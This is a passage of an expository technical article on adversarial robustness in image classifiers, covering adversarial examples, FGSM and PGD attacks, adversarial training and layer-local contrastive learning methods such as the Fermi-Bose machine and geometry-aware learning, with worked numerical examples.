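# Adversarial robustness without adversarial training: layer-local contrastive learning and its costs

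## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and local learning

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the model during training and trains it on them. This is partly effective, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

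Since 2024 a small group of researchers has proposed an alternative to adversarial training. They train a network one layer at a time, using only unaltered images and a loss that pulls the network's representations of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. They report that the trained network still resists adversarial attacks. This would be notable because the problem has been open for more than a decade. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge today's networks to be far less robust than human vision.

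### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns one of $k$ labels. A neural network computes this function in layers. Layer $l$ receives a list of numbers $h_{l-1}$ from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$, such as the hyperbolic tangent:

$$h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1}), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

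The lists $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the network's hidden representations of the image. A final classifier, the readout, converts the last of them into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the trained network classifies correctly.

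Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and treated the search for them as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$, while keeping every pixel of $x+r$ in the valid range from 0 to 1. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. Many of these examples also fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or a separate training set.

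Random noise is much less harmful than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. The digits became hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation near 0.06 made the attacked networks misclassify every image. A network can therefore do well on noisy images and still have no adversarial robustness.

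### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear score. Suppose that a classifier computes $w^\top x$, the sum of all pixels with each multiplied by its weight, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the score by $w^\top\delta$. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to push every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term of the sum then has the same sign, and the score moves by

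$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight.

An MNIST image has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. If a linear classifier gives each pixel a weight of size 0.01 and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction, each pixel shifts the score by only 0.001, but together they shift it by $784 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.784$. An image that scored 0.5 for the correct class now has a negative score. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be $\sqrt{784} \times 0.001 = 0.028$, 28 times smaller. The advantage of a chosen perturbation over a random one grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so large images are more vulnerable than small ones.

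The real shift may fall short of 0.784 because attackers clip the altered image's pixels to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so a background pixel already at 0 cannot go lower. A more serious problem is that deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart typically lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum is therefore exact for a linear score, but for a deep network it shows only that many tiny changes can add up. The effect can be large in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens with 1.6% error, and a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%.

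### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. The amount is the budget $\varepsilon$, and it depends on how one measures the size of a change. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

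Under the $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") limit, the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. In the linear example, the worst $\ell_2$ change is proportional to the weights and shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the shift is $0.5 \times 0.28 = 0.14$.

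*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 adversarially trained models, uses the budgets that have become standard. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. For ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, the budget is 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1. If pixels are scaled from −1 to 1, the same $\varepsilon$ is half as large a share of the range.

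A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. Other attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access to the model can still try a transfer attack, making adversarial examples on a substitute network and hoping they also fool the target model.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network they examined had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

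### Two gradient attacks

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, in order to make the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

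where $y$ is the correct label and $L$ the loss. This is the linear argument again, with the gradient in place of the weights. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other $\ell_\infty$ change could do more damage.

Because the loss curves, one long step may overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

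Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of changes the threat model allows, and $\Pi$ maps any point outside $S$ to the nearest point in $S$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually run the attack several times, each from a different random point within the budget.

The case for trusting PGD is partly empirical. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on the networks they examined and assumes that the gradient is useful to an attacker. Some defences make the gradient close to zero or point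 in an unhelpful direction, even though adversarial examples still exist. This defect is called gradient masking, and when it occurs, a failed gradient-based attack is not evidence of safety.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

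$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the attacker's problem, which is the maximum inside the brackets. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then makes one ordinary weight update using the resulting adversarial examples in place of the original images. The attack must be rerun after each update because the old adversarial examples were made for the old weights. Each PGD step takes a full forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with a ten-step attack takes eleven such passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

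Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version of adversarial training that needed less computation, with half of the loss on clean images and half on FGSM examples. On MNIST, it cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the inner loop and reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Later models have higher robust accuracy, but Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models is on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or similar architecture, depending on the data set and budget.

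### End-to-end and layer-local learning

Adversarial training is still end-to-end training, in which the whole network learns from a single loss at its output. Backpropagation carries the error signal from the last layer back to the first by the chain rule, which lets an early layer adjust to suit later layers. But the computer must keep every layer's activations in memory until the error signal returns, and no layer can update before then.

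Layer-local learning gives each layer its own loss, which depends on that layer's output, and updates only that layer's weights to reduce it. Activations still pass forward between layers, but gradients do not pass back. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling) expresses this rule as an operator between neighbouring parts of the network that passes its input on unchanged and has a gradient of zero. Layer-local learning can still be supervised, because labels come from the data set rather than from another layer and can go to every layer.

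Some local learning methods depart slightly from this definition. Löwe and colleagues split a 50-layer network into three blocks and let gradients flow within each block, so learning was local to each block rather than each layer. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained and froze each layer before moving on to the next, but they placed a small network on top of each layer to compute its loss and discarded it afterwards.

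People pursue local learning for reasons that have little to do with adversarial attacks. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists the usual ones: backpropagation is a doubtful model of how brains learn, and local rules let layers update in parallel with less communication between them. Local learning can also save memory. Löwe and colleagues needed 7.7 GB to train their comparison network end to end. Training the first block of their own network took 2.5 GB, but training all three blocks at once took 7.0 GB, so most of the saving depends on training the blocks one at a time. However, an early layer may discard information that a later one could have used. Mansur and Zylberberg found that their locally trained networks lagged on CIFAR-10 at ordinary widths and caught up only when the layers were very wide.

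Local learning restricts only how the layers are trained. Once trained, they form an ordinary network, so a white-box attacker can backpropagate from the output through all of them to the pixels and use FGSM and PGD without modification.

### Contrastive losses

A layer trained locally needs a loss that can be computed from its own representations, because it has no final prediction to compare with a label. Contrastive losses are a natural candidate because they depend only on distances between representations. They train the layer to place the two inputs of a positive pair close together and the two inputs of a negative pair far apart.

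The standard formula is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Take one input as the anchor, with representation $z$, and a set of $N$ others, of which one is its positive, $z^+$, and the remaining $N-1$ are negatives. In the form now common for images,

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(z, z_j)/\tau\big)},$$

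where sim is the cosine similarity, equal to 1 for two vectors in the same direction, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of the line-up, which makes the loss an ordinary cross-entropy for that guessing game. Suppose that the positive has similarity 0.9 to the anchor and each of three negatives 0.1. With $\tau = 0.5$ the probability is 0.62 and the loss 0.47; with $\tau = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.001, and this anchor has almost nothing left to teach. If the network maps every image to the same point, the probability is 1/4 and the loss 1.39. Without negatives that collapse would be a perfect solution, and *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) gives its prevention as the purpose of the negatives.

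Nothing in the formula settles which pairs are positive. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made them by augmentation: they cropped, recoloured and blurred one photograph twice at random, called the two results a positive pair, and treated every other image in the batch as a negative. This needs no labels. It also means that a second photograph of a dog counts as a negative for the first, and with ten equally common classes about a tenth of all negatives are of this mistaken kind. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the labels instead. Every image of the same class became a positive, and they averaged the loss over all of them:

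$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

with $P(i)$ the set of positives for image $i$ and every $z$ scaled to length 1. Augmentation teaches a network to disregard a particular list of alterations. Labels push it to disregard whatever varies within a class. Neither brings a worst-case perturbation into training.

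### The claim and its parts

Xie, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness*, combined these ideas in a network with one hidden layer. They chose pairs by label and replaced InfoNCE with a loss on squared distances. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, extended the approach to deeper networks and called it geometry-aware learning. Both groups claim that a network trained layer by layer on clean data, with a contrastive loss at each layer, can be both accurate and robust.

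The claim combines three conditions that researchers can vary separately: the learning is local, the loss is contrastive, and training uses no adversarial examples. Much of the evidence on locality, including the experiments of Löwe and colleagues and of Mansur and Zylberberg, concerns clean accuracy and has no direct bearing on attacks. The literature on contrastive losses is far larger, but nearly all of it concerns networks trained end to end. Khosla and colleagues reported better resistance to natural corruptions such as noise and blur, which, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not chosen to mislead the network. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP, a widely used model trained with a contrastive loss to match images with captions, is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a contrastive loss does not guarantee robustness in end-to-end training.

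The claim is attractive because training without adversarial examples avoids the computation of the inner attack loop. But leaving them out cannot explain any robustness, since ordinary training also leaves them out, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network above had a robust accuracy of 0%. If a local contrastive network does resist attack, the cause must be the locality, the contrastive loss, the combination of the two, or some less prominent choice, such as the penalty on large weights that Xie and colleagues included. Otherwise, the network may only appear robust because the attacks were too weak to find its adversarial examples.

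## Training a network layer by layer with a contrastive loss

The Fermi-Bose machine and geometry-aware learning come from the physicist Haiping Huang's research group. They differ mainly in the loss used at each layer. The Fermi-Bose machine sets a target for the distance between classes, while geometry-aware learning sets a target for the ratio of between-class to within-class distance and adds a classification loss at every layer.

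### The Fermi-Bose loss

The name is an analogy from physics. In *Fermi-Bose Machine* (2024), the first version of their paper, Xie and colleagues liken images with the same label to bosons, particles that can share a state, and images with different labels to fermions, which cannot and in effect repel one another. Apart from constant factors and the penalty on large weights, the loss for one layer is

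$$L = \sum_{i<j}\Big\{\delta(y_i,y_j)\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2 + \big[1-\delta(y_i,y_j)\big]\,\big[d_F-\|h_i-h_j\|^2\big]_+\Big\}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the layer's representation of image $i$, and $y_i$ is the image's label. The symbol $\delta(y_i,y_j)$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise, so it selects which of the two terms applies to a pair. The bracket $[u]_+$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues use a smoothed version, which makes the repulsion fade out gradually near the target.

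The first term is the squared distance between two images of the same class, so minimizing it pulls them together. The second is the amount by which the squared distance between two images of different classes falls short of a target distance, $d_F$. Without this target, the layer could lower its loss forever by pushing the classes further apart. Xie and colleagues identify the target as a key parameter of the method.

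The target applies to the squared distance, so $d_F = 4$ means a separation of 2. Settings borrowed from other contrastive work may need converting, because some losses use the unsquared distance. *Soft Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Phases of Matter* (2026), for example, describes the classical pairwise loss with a margin, or minimum Euclidean distance, of 1 between negative pairs.

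Squaring the distance also weakens the repulsion at close range. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to $h_i$ is $2(h_i-h_j)$ for a positive pair and $-2(h_i-h_j)$ for a negative pair inside the target, so both the pull and the push are proportional to the distance. Two images of different classes that land on the same point do not repel each other, even though their loss is at its maximum. The classical loss usually penalises the square of the shortfall in plain distance, $(m-d)^2$ for margin $m$ and distance $d$, and its push is strongest when the two points are close together. The Fermi-Bose loss therefore does less to separate representations that have collapsed together.

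### One update with numbers

As an illustration, take a layer with two units and three images. Images $a$ and $b$ belong to one class and $c$ to another. Their hidden vectors are

$$h_a=(0,\,0), \qquad h_b=(0.4,\,0), \qquad h_c=(0,\,0.3),$$

and the target is $d_F=1$. The squared distances are 0.16 between $a$ and $b$, 0.09 between $a$ and $c$, and 0.25 between $b$ and $c$. Image $a$ is thus closer to the image from the other class than to the one from its own. With the sharp form of the bracket, the loss is

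$$0.16 + (1-0.09) + (1-0.25) = 1.82.$$

To lower the loss, each vector moves against its gradient. The table shows the result of a step of size 0.1.

| Vector | Pull from its own class | Push from the other class | Total | Position after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_a$ | $(0.8,\,0)$ | $(0,\,-0.6)$ | $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ | $(0.08,\,-0.06)$ |
| $h_b$ | $(-0.8,\,0)$ | $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ | $(0,\,-0.6)$ | $(0.40,\,-0.06)$ |
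| $h_c$ | none | $(-0.8,\,1.2)$ | $(-0.8,\,1.2)$ | $(-0.08,\,0.42)$ |

Vector $a$ moves right, towards $b$, and down, away from $c$. Vector $b$ moves only down, because the pull towards $a$ and the sideways push from $c$ cancel. Vector $c$ moves up and to the left, away from both. The squared distance between $a$ and $b$ falls to 0.10, while the other two rise to 0.26 and 0.46. The loss drops to 1.39, and $a$ is now closer to $b$ than to $c$.

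A real update is less direct, because the developer can change only the layer's weights, which all three images share. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at $h_i$, and $x_i$ the input that the layer receives for image $i$. The change in weights is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_i (g_i\odot\phi'_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\phi'_i$ lists the slopes of the activation function at each unit, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The new weights then move every representation, and each image's gradient affects the others in proportion to how similar their inputs are.

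Suppose the three inputs have length 1, every two of them have an inner product of 0.9, and all slopes are about 1. Each pair contributes equal and opposite gradients to its two members, so the three gradients in the example sum to zero. With inputs this similar, most of the movement cancels, and each vector moves only a tenth as far as in the table. Separating images whose inputs to the layer are similar therefore takes many more steps, or much larger weights, than separating images whose inputs already differ.

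### Geometry-aware learning and its ratio

With several hidden layers, it becomes harder to control the geometry of each one accurately, so Ren and colleagues replaced the target distance with a target ratio. Their loss for a layer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right| + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

with

$$d_F=\sum_{i,j}\big[1-\delta(y_i,y_j)\big]\|h_i-h_j\|^2, \qquad d_B=\sum_{i,j}\delta(y_i,y_j)\|h_i-h_j\|^2.$$

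Here $d_F$ is the measured squared distance between images of different classes, summed over all such pairs, whereas in the Fermi-Bose loss it was a fixed target. $d_B$ is the same sum for images of the same class. The target is now $\alpha$, which Ren and colleagues set slightly above 1. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is a cross-entropy loss with weight $\beta$.

The formula uses totals, but Ren and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a ratio of mean distances, and the two are very different when there are many classes. Take a batch with the same number of images from each of $k$ classes. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance of an image from the mean of its class, and $D^2$ the average squared distance between two class means. Two images of the same class are then about $2\sigma^2$ apart on average, in squared distance, and two images of different classes $2\sigma^2+D^2$, so

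$$\frac{\text{mean between-class distance}}{\text{mean within-class distance}} \approx 1+\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This ratio is about 1 when the class means coincide and rises as they separate. The ratio of totals is larger by a factor of about $k-1$, because there are more pairs from different classes. With ten balanced classes, the ratio of totals cannot fall below 9. If the loss used totals with $\alpha=1.1$, the layer could not reach the target, and the first term would always push the class means together. Dividing each total by its number of pairs avoids this, and Ren and colleagues do so in their mathematical analysis of the two-class case. When two classes are equally common, totals and means give nearly the same ratio.

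A ratio of 1.1 is compatible both with classes that are easy to separate and with classes that overlap substantially, depending on how the variation within each class is distributed. The ratio means that $D^2=0.2\sigma^2$, so the class means are $0.45\sigma$ apart. The hidden layers in the main experiments have 1,000 units. If the variation within a class is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, its standard deviation along any one of them is $0.032\sigma$, so the means are 14 standard deviations apart and a linear readout could separate the classes almost perfectly. If the variation is instead confined to ten directions and the means differ along one of these, they are only 1.4 standard deviations apart, and for two bell-shaped classes the best dividing line would misclassify about 24% of the images.

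The ratio is also an average over all classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and if two classes overlapped completely, the overall average would still be 1.1 if the other 44 pairs averaged 1.102. In the Fermi-Bose loss, by contrast, every pair of images closer than the target adds its own penalty.

The cross-entropy term fills this gap. Ren and colleagues attach a linear readout to the layer, with fixed weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and discard it once the layer is trained. The layer must learn representations that this readout classifies correctly. Overlapping classes incur a heavy loss because no readout can tell them apart.

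The random readout may also explain why, as Ren and colleagues observe, the class centres end up at roughly right angles to one another. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. A layer that aligned each class with its own row of the random readout would therefore show much the same pattern, whatever the ratio term did.

### How the two losses differ in practice

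The three vectors of the earlier example show how much the methods can differ. Before the update, the mean squared distance was 0.17 between classes and 0.16 within the class, a ratio of 1.06. With a target of $\alpha = 1.1$, the ratio term in geometry-aware learning would be only 0.04, and a slight adjustment would bring the ratio to the target. The Fermi-Bose loss was 1.82, and reducing it required a large adjustment. After one Fermi-Bose step the ratio is 3.5, far above the target. From there the Fermi-Bose loss would continue to push the classes apart, while the ratio term would draw them together and spread the members of each.

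The ratio term reverses direction at $\alpha$ because the formula takes an absolute value. When the ratio is below $\alpha$, the term compresses each class and separates different ones, as in ordinary contrastive learning. When the ratio is above $\alpha$, the term spreads each class out and pulls different ones together. In experiments with a single hidden layer and a target of 1.1, Ren and colleagues found that the ratio settled slightly above the target. At that point the ratio term opposes further separation, so the pressure to separate the classes presumably comes from the cross-entropy term. This opposition also keeps each class from shrinking to a point, which preserves some dispersion within the class, as Ren and colleagues intend.

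The losses also respond differently to scale. Doubling every hidden vector quadruples all the squared distances, which moves a Fermi-Bose layer closer to its target or past it, but the ratio stays the same. A given value of $\alpha$ therefore means the same thing in layers of different widths, and shrinking all the vectors towards zero by the same factor doesn't lower the ratio.

That last property depends on the form of the loss. For their mathematical analysis, Ren and colleagues replace the absolute value with the square $(d_F-\alpha d_B)^2$, which they describe as equivalent. Both forms are zero when the ratio $d_F/d_B$ equals $\alpha$, but the squared form is also zero when all representations coincide, which makes both distances zero. Anyone who uses the squared form for its smoother gradient has to rely on the classification term to prevent this collapse.

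Finally, the Fermi-Bose machine uses labels only to determine which pairs attract or repel and to train the final readout, while geometry-aware learning also uses them to train each hidden layer to classify. This training is still local, because each layer's error signal comes from a fixed readout directly above it and not from later layers. But any robustness could come from the local classification loss as well as from the contrastive loss.

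### The training procedure

Ren and colleagues' main network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and ten outputs. They train it on MNIST, or on CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale and reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1. Every hidden unit uses the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps its activation between −1 and 1. The network does not otherwise rescale the hidden vectors.

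1. The developer draws a mini-batch of labelled images and passes it through the layers that are already trained, whose weights stay fixed, and then through the layer now in training.
2. The labels sort the images into same-class and different-class pairs. Xie and colleagues pair every image in the mini-batch with every other, so 100 images give 4,950 pairs.
3. The developer computes the layer's loss. In geometry-aware learning this includes the cross-entropy from the temporary readout.
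4. The gradient of this loss changes the weights of the current layer and no others.
5. After enough mini-batches, the developer fixes the layer's weights, discards any temporary readout and starts on the next layer, which receives the finished layer's output as its input.
6. When all the hidden layers are finished, the developer trains a new readout on the last one to predict the class, and keeps it.

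Anyone implementing this method should probably attach a temporary readout to every layer as it is trained. In their text, Ren and colleagues mention the readout only for layers $l<L-1$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, which taken literally would mean that only the first of three layers gets one. But their diagram shows one on the second layer, and their conclusion describes a random classifier at every layer.

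Because the finished layers never change, the developer can run the training set through them once and store their outputs. For MNIST's 60,000 training images and a layer of 1,000 units, this takes 240 MB at four bytes per number. Training the third layer then takes little more computation than training a network with one hidden layer. The stored outputs would be useless if the images changed during training, as they do with random cropping or adversarial training.

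The ratio also takes less computation than the number of pairs suggests. The sum of squared distances over all pairs in a group equals the size of the group times the sum of squared distances from its mean, so the developer can calculate $d_F$ and $d_B$ from the means and spreads of the classes without comparing any two images directly. The Fermi-Bose loss does not allow this shortcut, because the developer has to check each different-class pair against the target separately.

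### Choosing the target

In the Fermi-Bose machine, a suitable target depends on the layer's width. Suppose that the squared distance is a plain sum over units and that each unit's activation lies between −1 and 1. Each unit then adds at most 4 to the squared distance between two images, so the maximum in a layer of $N$ units is $4N$. Ten classes cannot all be that far from one another. A single unit separates them most when it gives five classes +1 and the other five −1, which separates 25 of the 45 pairs. The average squared distance between classes is therefore at most $4N\times 25/45$, or about $2.2N$. This limit is about 2,200 for 1,000 units and 220 for 100 units.

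If the target is above this limit, some classes repel each other however long training lasts. The activations drift towards −1 and 1, where the hyperbolic tangent is almost flat and the gradients nearly vanish. A histogram of the activations shows this clearly. If the target is very low, most pairs from different classes start out farther apart than the target and do not repel. Only the attraction within classes remains, and because the classes share the layer's weights, it can shrink all the distances until pairs from different classes are closer than the target again. The classes then end up close together, and a small change to an input may move an image from one class to another.

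In geometry-aware learning, a ratio of about 1 means that the class means coincide, so $\alpha$ has to be above 1 for the ratio term to help separate them. The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the layer. Ren and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and measured accuracy separately at each of the three hidden layers. Greedy training makes this search practical. Ten values of each setting give 100 combinations per layer, so tuning each layer and freezing it before tuning the next takes 300 trials. Trying every combination for all three layers together would take a million. However, the best setting for the first layer on its own may not be the best one for the layers above it.

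The value of $\beta$ alone doesn't show how much each term contributes to the loss. If the 1,000 activations in a layer have a typical size of 0.5, a random readout with unit variance produces scores with a standard deviation of about 16. Before training, the correct class would score about 24 points below the highest-scoring one on average, giving a cross-entropy of roughly 24, while the ratio might be off by 0.1. With $\beta=1$, which Ren and colleagues used in their single-layer experiments, the classification term would account for nearly all of the loss at the start. Logging the two gradients separately would show whether the geometry term is having any effect.

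### Choosing the pairs

The mix of same-class and different-class pairs can determine whether a Fermi-Bose layer collapses. As long as every different-class pair is closer than the target distance, the loss equals a constant plus $A-B$, where $A$ is the total squared distance over same-class pairs and $B$ is the total over different-class pairs. Shrinking all the representations by the same factor moves $A-B$ towards zero. This lowers the loss when $A$ is greater than $B$, so the layer tends to collapse. When $B$ is greater, shrinking raises the loss, so the layer tends to expand.

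In the worked example, $A$ was 0.16 and $B$ was 0.34, so the vectors spread out. If the same-class pair had counted three times, $A$ would have been 0.48, and shrinking all three vectors to zero would have lowered the loss. Pairing every image with every other normally keeps a layer far from this collapse, because different-class pairs greatly outnumber same-class pairs. A batch with ten images from each of ten classes has 4,500 different-class pairs and 450 same-class pairs, but oversampling the same-class pairs removes this protection.

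Equal numbers of positive and negative pairs are common elsewhere. *Soft Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Phases of Matter* uses them, but cautions that the sampling strategy can matter as much as the loss, and that such a simple scheme works mainly because the data set is simple and the labels are known. An equal split is riskier for a Fermi-Bose layer than for the classical loss. Before training, images of different classes may be only slightly further apart than images of the same class, so $A$ and $B$ would be almost equal, and the penalty on large weights could be enough to make the layer shrink.

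Ren and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden units to tell zeros from ones, and varied $\rho$, the share of pairs that come from different classes. Test error fell as $\rho$ rose. They attribute this to the extra information about how the classes differ, and report a consistent result for deeper networks. In a single batch of two classes, however, $\rho$ can hardly exceed one half. A batch of 100 images split evenly has $\rho=0.51$, and one split 90 to 10 has $\rho=0.18$. The two-class experiment therefore supports keeping the classes balanced, but is weak evidence on whether someone training on ten classes should add more different-class pairs.

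Small batches cause a different problem. If every image in a batch belongs to a different class, $d_B$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. This happens in about half of batches of four images drawn at random from ten equally common classes, and in about 60% of batches of 32 drawn from 1,000 such classes. Choosing a few classes for each batch and drawing several images from each avoids the problem.

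### Depth, width and when to stop

Adding layers is worthwhile only if each one improves on the one below. Ren and colleagues found that classification accuracy rose from the first hidden layer to the third. A builder can check this by training a readout on each finished layer and comparing the readouts' accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy falls from one layer to the next, the upper layer has discarded information about the classes that no later layer can recover. The remedy is to retrain that layer with a different target or more units, then retrain every layer above it.

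More units give the classes more directions in which to differ, and Mansur and Zylberberg's results on very wide layers suggest that local learning benefits from this. But in the Fermi-Bose machine, the target $d_F$ has to change with the width. Doubling the width roughly doubles squared distances, so a fixed target that used to keep the classes apart may have no effect. The ratio in geometry-aware learning does not need this correction, although the scores from the random readout grow with the square root of the width, which changes the effective weight of the cross-entropy term.

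Neither loss is a good stopping criterion by itself. With the sharp form of the bracket, the Fermi-Bose loss reaches zero only when all the images of a class have the same representation, so minimizing it fully erases every difference within a class. In geometry-aware learning, the gradient of the ratio term does not shrink as the ratio approaches $\alpha$, because the absolute value has a constant slope on either side. With a fixed step size, the ratio may therefore keep oscillating around $\alpha$.

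The ratio of mean distances on held-out images and the accuracy of a freshly trained readout are more informative. If the ratio is well above 1 on the training images but close to 1 on held-out ones, the layer has memorised its training set. If all distances fall towards zero and the readout gives every image the same label, the layer has collapsed. A layer can also lose the class information while its representations remain widely spread. The ratio then stays near 1, and a ten-class readout is right about 10% of the time.

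## Why separating classes inside the network might resist attack

The intuitive argument for local contrastive learning is that if a hidden layer packs the images of each class together and leaves wide gaps between classes, the decision boundary can run through a region where few images fall. A small change to an image should then not carry it across the boundary. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument for the Fermi-Bose machine. But a small change may still carry the image across, because the attacker changes pixels, and a tiny change in the pixels can become a large one in the hidden layer, where the gaps are.

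### The statistical-mechanics analysis

Xie and colleagues analyse a much smaller model than the one they train on MNIST. It has $N$ inputs and a single unit with output $\tanh(z)$, where $z=w^\top x$. The data come from two Gaussian clouds with labels $y=\pm1$. Each input coordinate has mean $my/N$ and variance $\Delta^2/N$, so $m$ sets the distance between the clouds and $\Delta$ sets their width. The unit learns from $P$ pairs with the Fermi-Bose loss, including the penalty on large weights. $N$ and $P$ grow without limit in a fixed ratio.

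The analysis treats the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as an energy, rather than following training step by step. It gives every possible weight vector a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \mathcal{L}}$, so a large $\beta$ favours the weights with the lowest loss. Xie and colleagues average over random data sets using the replica method from the physics of disordered magnets. They calculate with $n$ copies of the system, assume the copies are interchangeable, and let $n$ go to zero. This is not fully rigorous, so they checked it with belief propagation, an algorithm that estimates the weights for one particular data set. The two methods agreed closely with 200 inputs.

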